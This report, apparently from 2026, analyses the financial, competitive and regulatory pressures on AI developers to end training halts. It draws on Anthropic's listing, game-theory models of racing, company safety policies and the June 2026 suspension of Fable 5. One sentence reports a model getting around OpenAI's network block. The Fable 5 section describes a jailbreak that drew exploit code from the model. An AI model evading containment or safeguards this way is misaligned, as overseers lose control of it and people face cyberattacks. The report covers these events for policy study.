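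Shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money, because the company must sell a larger part of itself to raise the same sum. Selling $50 billion of new shares would reduce existing holders' portion of the company by about 3.7 per cent at a value of $1.3 trillion, and by about 7.1 per cent at half that value. Anthropic raised so much in November that it may not need to sell shares again soon. Until it does, the share price mainly affects its shareholders, including staff.

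### What the directors may weigh

Anthropic is a for-profit company incorporated as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. According to the registration statement, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit, which is developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

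Directors of an ordinary Delaware company could also order a long halt, because courts give them wide latitude and they could argue that a catastrophe would ruin the shareholders. But they would ultimately have to justify the halt by its value to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic's directors can also count harm to outsiders as a reason to halt, even if the company would never have to pay for it. Anthropic warned investors that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities at a cost to near-term shareholder value, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*.

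Directors decide how to strike the balance. One board could cite the duty to balance to prolong a halt, and another with the same evidence could cite it to restart training, on the grounds that better models cure diseases and that shareholders had waited long enough. Delaware's statute protects either decision if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, so people whom a dangerous model might harm cannot do so unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must hold 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A safety-minded investor could meet that threshold with about 20,600 Anthropic shares at the first-day closing price.

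OpenAI's for-profit company is also a public benefit corporation, but its directors face a stricter rule on safety and security. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general announced that on these matters the directors would have to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The rule therefore excludes commercial considerations from a decision to end a halt only if the directors agree that it is a safety question. A dispute over whether a halt should cover smaller training runs, for example, could look like ordinary research planning.

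Investors may pay less for shares because of these restrictions. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status could lead some investors to discount its shares. There was little sign of a discount on the first day of trading, although nobody knows what price the same company would have fetched with an ordinary structure.

### Lenders, and suppliers who own shares

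Lenders receive only the agreed interest, while shareholders gain from every increase in the company's value. Lenders therefore have less reason to want a risky new model and more reason to fear an accident that would bankrupt the company. They might be the calmest of Anthropic's backers for the first few months of a halt, but that would change if the halt went on so long that the company might miss a payment.

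Some of the borrowing takes place outside Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reported in June that Apollo and Blackstone, two large investment firms, were arranging a debt deal of roughly $36 billion. A separate company would borrow the money, buy Google-designed AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would take on part of the lenders' risk that the chips lose value. Under such a deal, Anthropic would owe rent during a halt, and Broadcom, which also sells computing equipment, would have its own reason to want the chips in demand.

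Lenders can press the company directly by charging more or refusing to lend again. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, and its riskier debt yields around 8.5 per cent. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reported that Amodei told CNBC on listing day that he hoped the company would reach investment grade and wanted to use debt at some point. On $100 billion of borrowing, each percentage point of interest costs $1 billion a year. Rating agencies look at how reliably a company's income covers its bills, so a company seeking a better rating has a reason to avoid making its revenue less predictable.

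Google and Amazon each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, rent computing capacity to it and sell access to its models. Strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Amazon will receive an average of about $11 billion a year under its minimum contract with Anthropic, whether or not Anthropic trains anything. But a 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's share price would cost Amazon more than $10 billion on paper, nearly as much as a year of those payments. A halt would therefore affect Amazon more as a shareholder than as a supplier, at least until Anthropic had to decide whether to order more capacity.

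Suppliers can press the company in ways that ordinary shareholders cannot. They can decide how soon to deliver new capacity, what to charge for anything beyond the contract, and how prominently to offer Claude to their own customers. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the large cloud providers might favour their own AI models on pricing, placement and access to computing. Some of them also control future funding. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes an agreement in April under which Amazon would invest $5 billion at once and up to $20 billion more if certain milestones were met. If any of those milestones depended on Anthropic's growth, a long halt could delay the money. Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic depends on Amazon instead, opening as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

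The contract that SpaceX disclosed in May allowed either side to withdraw with 90 days' notice, though the companies have since amended their agreements. Such a clause would let a halted developer cut its costs, but it would also let a supplier that competes with the developer withdraw capacity the developer might need when it resumed training.

Because the same companies buy each other's shares and sign contracts with each other, they can also run into trouble together. The International Monetary Fund has warned, as Yeni Şafak reported, that if AI earned less than expected, share prices could fall, debts could become harder to repay and promised revenue might never arrive. A halt at one developer would probably not cause this, but the risk gives the largest suppliers a reason to want reassuring news from every developer.

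### Founders and staff with shares

The people who make the decisions at Anthropic also own large stakes in it. The seven founders together hold about 10 per cent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price. Each holds more than 240 million shares, counting some options, and would lose roughly $2.4 billion on paper if the share price fell 10 per cent from its first-day close. The listing also made thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper.

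The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carried a Reuters report, said Anthropic had insulated itself from investor pressure. The arrangement protects the founders from other people's financial interests, but they still have their own. Anthropic intends only the trustees in this structure to have no financial stake, and they can only choose directors.

Wealth on this scale may not work as a simple incentive. Amodei called for a slower industry weeks before a share sale that valued his stake at $20 billion, and someone with that much might not care much about losing $2 billion. Employees have more ordinary reasons to care, such as a mortgage or a plan to leave. Like most existing shareholders, they can't sell all their shares for up to 180 days after the offering, until mid-May 2027, though non-founder employees could sell up to 10 per cent from the first day. Founders and other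 large holders face limits for up to a year.

When Anthropic decides in January whether to begin its delayed pre-training, most of its staff will still own shares that they can't sell. If it extends the delay and the share price falls, they won't be able to limit their losses, and they work alongside the people making the decision. Some have reduced their own stake in the outcome by pledging shares to charity, though the charities would still receive less if the price fell. According to thezvi, a special class of employee shares gives votes on certain matters almost entirely in proportion to those pledges, so the staff with the most formal influence tend to be those who have pledged the most.

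The founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering for about $1.9 billion. That was a little over 1 per cent of their combined holdings, so almost all of their wealth still depends on what the company does next.

### OpenAI postpones its listing

Altman explicitly linked a listing to safety decisions. In late September he told Bloomberg that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it wanted to make some decisions "without the pressure of being a newly public company". Torrence, Ludlow and Ghaffary reported his remarks in *OpenAI eyes raising $30 billion in funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, in the week that OpenAI announced it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. He may have had other motives, such as wanting to see how investors treated Anthropic first. But by saying that public shareholders would make safety decisions harder, he admitted that their reaction could influence him.

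OpenAI still needed investors while it remained private. It raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, with Amazon committing $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. In September it sought at least $30 billion more, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, to fund itself until it could list. It later lowered its goal to between $15 billion and $20 billion. By 6 November it had received about $11 billion, the first part of that round, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

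The lower valuation cost OpenAI's existing owners very little. Raising $20 billion at $1.25 trillion gives new investors about 1.6 per cent of the company, against 1.4 per cent at the price it first wanted. The smaller amount raised matters more. Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had computing commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and early in 2026 the company gave investors a lower spending target of roughly $600 billion by 2030. Even that target averages well over $100 billion a year, so $20 billion would cover only weeks of spending. OpenAI has filed for a listing confidentially and has not published a prospectus, so outsiders can't tell how much of this spending it would have to keep up during a halt.

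Private investors may also have more influence over a halt than public ones. Anthropic's new shareholders bought at a fixed price and can now only vote, sell or complain. A fund considering a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI can ask when training will resume before it sends the money. Suppliers that invest can do the same, and OpenAI would have to answer them during negotiations. But a private company has no share price for its staff and the press to follow every day, so OpenAI could hold back a model in September without an immediate market reaction.

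### How investors responded to the slowdown

Prospective buyers lowered their estimates of Anthropic's value in the autumn, but the reductions followed news about the company's growth and the wider market more closely than news about pacing. In early October, about three weeks after Amodei called for a slower industry, buyers still put Anthropic's fair value at up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. They lowered their estimates to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion after the company briefed them on its finances later that month, and again after the Nasdaq 100 fell by 6.4 per cent on 5 November. If investors regarded halts as very costly, the news about pacing should have lowered the estimates.

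OpenAI had been considering a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but it sought $1.4 trillion in the same week that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. One person told Bloomberg that investors were driving demand for the round. When OpenAI cut its goal, reports linked the decision to a sell-off in AI shares and doubts about infrastructure spending. Anthropic disclosed its delayed pre-training in October, and three weeks later investors paid more for its shares than it had asked.

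These figures come mostly from negotiations that unnamed people described to reporters, and good news arrived at the same time. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched Astra and that its revenue was running at $50 billion a year. The halts were also short, and Anthropic had named a month for starting its delayed run. Investors seem to have treated the halts as brief delays. In the example firm's case, a brief delay reduced the company's value far less than a lasting loss of growth did. Investors' response to an indefinite halt has not yet been tested.

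Some investors could even welcome a slowdown. That autumn, the market worried mainly that AI companies were spending too much. Janice Quek, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, told WGCU that people were concerned about an AI bubble and about whether the investment would earn a return. Less training would ease that concern. Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models raised the question of whether AI companies could keep growing. An investor who shared that doubt might rather see a halt than another incident.

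Most of the savings, however, are out of reach once the developer has signed its contracts. Anthropic must pay at least $417 billion regardless. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, competition for computing power is so intense that the company could probably find a use for any spare capacity. But a developer that gave up capacity during a halt might have trouble getting it back. A slowdown would ease spending mainly by reducing what developers agree to buy in later years, which would happen only if they expected the slowdown to last.

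Chip makers and data-centre builders would then lose orders from developers. Mint's *OpenAI raises $11 billion at $1.25 trillion valuation*, citing Reuters, reported that in early November investors were weighing whether tighter regulation and slower data-centre investment could end the rally in American shares. Less than two weeks later Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC, which all make chips or supply the chip industry, bought Anthropic shares in the private placement, alongside Google and Microsoft. Anthropic's chief executive has asked the industry to slow down, but its shareholders now include companies that profit when developers train larger models.

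## How does a rival's progress change the case for staying halted?

Investors and suppliers give a halted developer financial reasons to resume training. When a competitor makes progress, managers can also argue for resuming on safety grounds, saying that if the company stays halted, a less careful developer will take the lead and everyone will be worse off. Managers may believe this, and they may be right, but resuming would also serve the company's financial interests.

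### How fast a lead disappears

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From then until June 2026, seventeen other models took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 held it longest, for 98 days.

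A company can keep the lead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini was in first place for 96 days before o1 replaced it, and OpenAI led for 194 consecutive days in total. The record passed from one company to another 12 times between GPT-4's release and late 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. Excluding GPT-4's long spell, a company's lead has lasted a little under three months on average.

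These counts are also sensitive to tiny differences, because Epoch treats any higher score as a new leader. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Counting only clear changes of leader would make several of the leads moderately longer.

OpenAI's halts of two weeks in August and 11 days in September were short compared with a lead of seven weeks or three months. Anthropic's two-month delay to pre-training is closer to a typical lead, although customers would notice it only when the resulting model came out late.

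Companies also regain the lead. OpenAI lost first place to Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and had it back by September. A developer that says it can't risk falling behind therefore has to explain why it would stay behind this time. It might answer that AI is starting to speed up AI research, so an early lead could grow instead of fading. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If rivals had such a model, a two-month halt would put the developer as far behind as a four-month halt would have before. The index can't settle this, because its history comes almost entirely from a period when people did most of the research.

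Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of these models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its *Open-weight models* page gives newer figures for particular skills, and these gaps are longer, at six to seven months in cybersecurity (published in October) and about seven months on a test of furniture assembly. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten months for earlier models. It found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched an Anthropic model from February on short hacking tasks and one from the previous November on longer ones.

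OpenAI slowed work on Astra because of cybersecurity concerns, so the most relevant gap for a halt like that is how far open-weight models trail in cybersecurity. If a developer stopped because its model was too good at hacking, an open-weight model with similar skills would probably appear about half a year later, and nobody could withdraw it or control who used it. Open-weight models already do some damage. Epoch's researchers reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

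A developer could cite these figures against a long halt, since halting for a year would not keep such skills out of circulation that long. But the figures also support a halt of a few months, during which defenders could repair software before the skills spread widely. The gap might even lengthen during a halt, because some followers may train their models partly on the outputs of leading ones and would have nothing better to copy until the leaders resumed.

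### The argument and its weak points

The argument for resuming because of rivals can be set out in four lines:

1. A rival will go on training whatever we do.
2. The rival is less careful than we are.
3. The world is safer with us in the lead than with the rival in the lead.
4. So we should resume, even though we have not met our lifting condition.

Every leading developer can claim that its rivals will go on regardless. OpenAI can point to Anthropic, Anthropic to OpenAI, and both to China. This argument treats a rival's decision as fixed, when it partly depends on what the rival expects others to do. Companies do seem to respond to one another. Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's call for a slower industry, though each company had its own reasons for holding back training that autumn. Companies can also influence one another to be less cautious. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the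 research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use a weaker policy at Anthropic as an excuse to weaken theirs.

The claim is more plausible for developers abroad, who may ignore what an American company does, but they have been further behind. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with gaps of four to 14 months. The rivals most likely to overtake a halted American developer within weeks are therefore other American developers, which work under the same government and could most easily agree to stop too.

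Outsiders can't easily check a developer's claim to be more careful than its rival, and the companies that make this claim can't all be right. A developer in a halt is also in a weak position to make it, because its model has just crossed a danger threshold or its safeguards have just failed. It can fairly reply that a careless company would never have run the test, or would have ignored the result. But if stopping is the evidence of its care, restarting before it has met the lifting condition removes much of that evidence.

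Even if the developer is more careful than its rival, it may still be wrong to think that resuming makes the world safer, because it is comparing two risks when it should probably add them. As an invented example, say the rival's next model has a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the halted developer's has a 3 per cent chance. If the developer stays halted, the risk is 4 per cent. If it resumes, the rival's risk remains, and the chance that at least one of the two models causes a catastrophe is 1 − (0.96 × 0.97), or about 6.9 per cent. To break even, the developer would have to use its lead to cut the rival's risk from 4 per cent to about 1 per cent.

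A leading developer might influence its rivals' safety practices. Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its own. But Anthropic had this influence by publishing a strict policy, and it isn't clear that it also needed the best model at the time. Anthropic also argues that a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research. This is partly true, since findings about old models may not apply to new ones. The argument is weaker for a halt of a few months, because the developer can still study the models it has.

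Comparing a model's risks with those of a rival's model is sounder for some dangers than for others. If criminals can already download a model that writes working attacks, a second model with the same skill, sold with restrictions, adds little to what they can do. The comparison is a poor guide when the danger is that a developer will lose control of its own model during training. In September, a model got around OpenAI's network block, and another company's carelessness would not have made that model any easier to contain.

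A fixed limit does not depend on what rivals do. If no developer could train a model with more than a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, both invented companies, at 3 and 4 per cent, would have to stop. If each instead had only to be safer than the other, or to add only a little to the existing risk, the company at 3 per cent could go ahead, and the company at 4 per cent could then argue that its model adds only slightly to the danger.

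### A game with two firms

A simple game shows why two firms might both resume even if each would prefer that both stayed halted. Firms A and B have each halted training, and each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stay halted or resume. The numbers stand for how good each outcome is for each firm, all things considered.

| | B stays halted | B resumes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays halted** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
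| **A resumes** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B stays halted, A gets 4 by resuming and 3 by waiting. If B resumes, A gets 2 by resuming and 1 by waiting. So A does better by resuming whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both resume and get 2 each, although each would have had 3 if both had waited. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither firm is greedy or reckless.

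Now suppose that a firm which resumes before it has met its lifting condition pays a penalty worth 2.

| | B stays halted | B resumes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays halted** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |
| **A resumes** | A gets 2, B gets 1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B stays halted, A now gets 3 by waiting and 2 by resuming. If B resumes, A gets 1 by waiting and 0 by resuming. Waiting is better in both cases, so both firms wait. Any penalty above 1 would be enough, because without a penalty a firm never gains more than 1 by resuming. The penalty could be a fine, a lost contract or serious damage to the firm's reputation, as long as the firm expects to incur it.

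The penalty also has to apply to both firms. If only A faces it, A waits and B resumes, so A gets 1 and B gets 4. Developers fear this outcome when they expect a government to restrain them but not their foreign competitors.

The result depends on the payoffs, and a firm that fears its own model would choose different ones. Suppose resuming alone is worth only 2.5 to a firm because it takes seriously the chance that its model will do great harm. If B waits, A now prefers to wait too, since both waiting is worth 3 to A. If B resumes, A still prefers to resume. Both waiting and both resuming are then stable outcomes, and which one happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In that case, a credible public promise to wait if the other waits could be enough to keep both waiting. It would not be enough in the original game, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

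Real developers also face the choice repeatedly. If each firm waits as long as the other does and resumes for good once the other resumes, the first to resume gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. Waiting is at least as good as resuming if the firm gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one. Each firm must also be able to see whether the other has stopped. That would have been difficult in August, when OpenAI's pause covered only some training runs.

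Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models a race in which each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, instead of simply halting or resuming. A team's score is its given capability minus its safety level, so more safety means slower progress. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance that the AI causes no disaster equals that team's safety level. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or how much each minds another team winning. In a disaster everyone gets 0.

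Take two teams that know each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To win, the other team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which makes winning worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Cutting safety therefore pays whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the leader can afford to be only this careful:

**s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1**

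With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. That chance falls to 50% with a lead of 0.25 and to zero with a lead of 0.5. Halving the enmity has the same effect as doubling the lead. In this model, a developer that sees a rival's victory as nearly as bad as a disaster is therefore more dangerous than one that minds losing less.

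The paper also finds that adding teams generally increases the danger, as does giving them more information about one another's capabilities. Public rankings such as Epoch's provide that information and so could add to the danger, but outsiders need them to check a company's claim that a rival is about to overtake it. However, the paper's model describes one race with a single, final winner, while the lead in the industry has so far changed every few months. The model fits better if managers believe that the next lead could be permanent, as some may.

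### What company policies say about rivals

Some developers' safety policies account for what rivals do. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its own restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would press the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote. The opening of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and many readers took it as a firm promise to pause.

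Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic still commits to some safeguards whatever its rivals do, including its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It turned several stronger measures, such as security that can stop hackers working for a state, into recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with demanding safeguards and let Anthropic lower them if competitors did less, whereas the new one starts with lighter safeguards and adds stronger ones only if other companies do so or Anthropic has a clear lead.

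If a developer's policy on halting depends on having a clear lead, a halt is least likely when the race is closest. If a clear lead meant three months, Anthropic would seldom have had one, judging by how often the record has passed between developers. The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives much the same result, because a leader with a small lead takes little care. Such a policy may realistically describe how a company would behave under competition, but it gives outsiders little reason to expect a halt that the company thinks would hurt it.

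Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its managers thought that if the company slowed down alone, it would fall behind and less responsible developers could take the lead. Tests had also proved less conclusive than they had hoped. A model could come close to a threshold without anyone being sure that it had crossed it, which made it harder to persuade governments and other companies to act. Federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also argued that no single company could put some of the highest safeguards in place alone, citing a RAND report that called the strictest security standard "currently not possible".

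Williams and Freund's first reaction was rather negative. They thought that without the commitment Anthropic was more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a real pause would have warned the public more strongly than a report admitting high risk. They also argued that if no company can stop alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had said that sufficient regulation didn't look likely.

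They became more positive on closer reading. In their view, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used the footnote to escape it, or dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred the last option, and had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's honesty, but it also implies that competition had made the promise unreliable before Anthropic withdrew it.

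The new policy does put a check on using rivals' progress as a reason to proceed. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and if it goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that others already create, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trustees have no stake in the company, so they should be better placed than the founders to reject a convenient argument. Since late April the trust has also been able to request an outside review of these reports. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same, so a careful rival could raise Anthropic's standards.

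Readers of the new version asked whether Anthropic could still pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it could do so whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Its later delay to pre-training was a pause of that kind.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared.

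This clause is narrower than the general argument about rivals because it applies only if a rival has released something. A lead in training is not enough, so read strictly, the clause would not have allowed OpenAI to cut short its August pause because Anthropic was catching up. But the promise to remain more protective than the rival is a weak limit. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, OpenAI requires 8, and a careless developer releases a model at 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. If every company had the same clause, they could all settle just above the least careful of them. The requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully stands in the way, but OpenAI's own leadership judges whether the company has met it.

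Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, made the point more generally in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It presented some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, saying that they do little good unless all the relevant developers adopt them, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others did the same. Google DeepMind, like the other two companies, can make its restraint conditional on its rivals' restraint, and if each waits for the others to act first, none of them has to act.

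Even if a company's promise to halt made no exception for a rival's progress, the company would still be under pressure to keep training. With a rival a few weeks behind, it could avoid breaking the promise by deciding that the condition for halting had not been met. Anthropic said its old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could require very costly safeguards or a pause.

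## How can a developer get a halt lifted or its trigger read more narrowly?

How a developer can end a halt early depends on who imposed it. If a government did, the company must persuade officials or get the law they act under changed. If the company imposed the halt on itself, it can interpret the trigger so that it no longer covers its model, and it may not have to persuade anyone outside. No government appears to have ordered a leading developer to stop training so far. The closest case is a June 2026 order that stopped Anthropic from selling two models.

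### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted cybersecurity partners. Within two days researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

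*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about a jailbreak affecting two of its models. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the problem to White House officials on a call about something else, and they sent him to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary. The next day, 12 June, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. Just after 5 p.m., Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so by 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

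The order stopped sales of the models and kept some of Anthropic's staff from using them, but it did not stop training, and Anthropic's other models stayed on sale. The company still had strong reasons to want a quick reversal. The affected models were its newest products, and it had just raised $65 billion and filed confidentially for its share sale.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, argued that the jailbreak had revealed a few minor, already known flaws, which other companies' models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also suspected that no developer could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Amodei reportedly spent the weekend calling officials, and Anthropic's technical staff were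 in Washington by Sunday. Officials were said to want safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts think impossible. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal.

Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A person familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had no sign before the ultimatum that the government saw Fable 5 as a security threat. Administration officials described several tense calls and an attempt to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, according to The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*. Both accounts could be true if all the calls took place on the Friday.

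Anthropic then changed its negotiators and its product. Tom Brown, another co-founder, met Lutnick and other senior officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Wingrove and Metz (2026) for *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*. Anthropic also trained a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers regained access the next day.

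Anthropic had made all its public arguments by the first weekend, so they did not win the reversal by themselves. The restrictions ended later, after the company had acted on the specific finding, which is roughly how a halt should end. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also lists offers to the government that had little to do with the jailbreak: early access to future models, staff to work beside government testers, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the Commerce Department kept the right to bring back licensing if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

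It is harder to tell whether the order was justified. Anthropic tested eight other models, several of them much weaker than Fable 5, and found that all eight could produce the same demonstration of the flaw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with access to the models could check it. If the result is right, the government removed a product over something that customers could already get from other models.

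Officials told Anthropic that the restrictions would end once they had dealt with the security concerns, but apparently published no standard for deciding when that had happened. Wingrove and Metz could not establish what Anthropic had to do to satisfy them. When Lutnick announced the lifting, he said that working with Anthropic would strengthen America's leadership in AI, which is a commercial and political aim as well as a security one. The legal basis was also doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems. A weak legal case and an interest in the company's success would each give officials a reason to settle.

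Not all the pressure was to lift restrictions. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its chief executive's call set off the restrictions, though nobody knows whether he expected them. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the White House's request, though it objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Hadas Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*).

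### What developers ask Washington for

Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI spent $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company, according to Ashley Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, estimated in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* that Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip maker Nvidia together spent 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

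These sums are tiny for the companies. About 17 minutes of sales covered Anthropic's third-quarter lobbying budget. Lobbying disclosures also omit much of what matters, such as a co-founder's meeting with the commerce secretary if the company doesn't count his time. Low reported spending is therefore poor evidence that a company has little influence.

The disclosures show which subjects the companies raised, but not what they asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that Anthropic spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter, focusing on export controls, cybersecurity and safety standards. The restrictions were in force for most of the second half of June. In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied Congress, the White House and several departments on security tests for its most advanced models and on antitrust protection for competitors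 that share information. Antitrust protection could help halts last, because developers that want to stop together need to discuss it and risk breaking competition law if they do.

Anthropic publicly supports giving the government power over its models. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared frontier models to aircraft and called for an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted this power limited to those four dangers, with protection against political favouritism.

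Anthropic held this view before the June order, since its 12 June statement refers to having already expressed it in public. The power it supports covers only release, so a developer could keep training a model that the government had blocked. Under the draft bill that Anthropic later circulated, the government would also have to convince a federal judge that large-scale harm was imminent. On Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak, the June order would almost certainly have failed that test. So the company is asking for a regulator that could block its releases, but with a trigger high enough that the only order it has received would have been unlawful. After June, it had good reason to want a judge involved, apart from its revenue.

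Critics on the right see the whole effort as self-interested. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that regulation would burden new companies more than rich ones, and that a coordinated slowdown would let the present leaders cut their spending without fear of being overtaken. The first complaint is weaker against Amodei's proposal than against regulation in general, because its computing threshold would exempt small developers. The second is plausible. If it is right, leading developers have a commercial interest in a halt that binds them all, and a company faces pressure to end a halt early mainly when it stops alone.

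### Money in the midterm elections

Developers and their leaders also funded political campaigns in 2026. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favours light federal regulation, had raised more than $125 million by February, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Public First, on the other side, has received money from Anthropic and Amodei. Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit arm $20 million, which may be spent only on educating the public about AI policy, according to a spokesman quoted in an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat.

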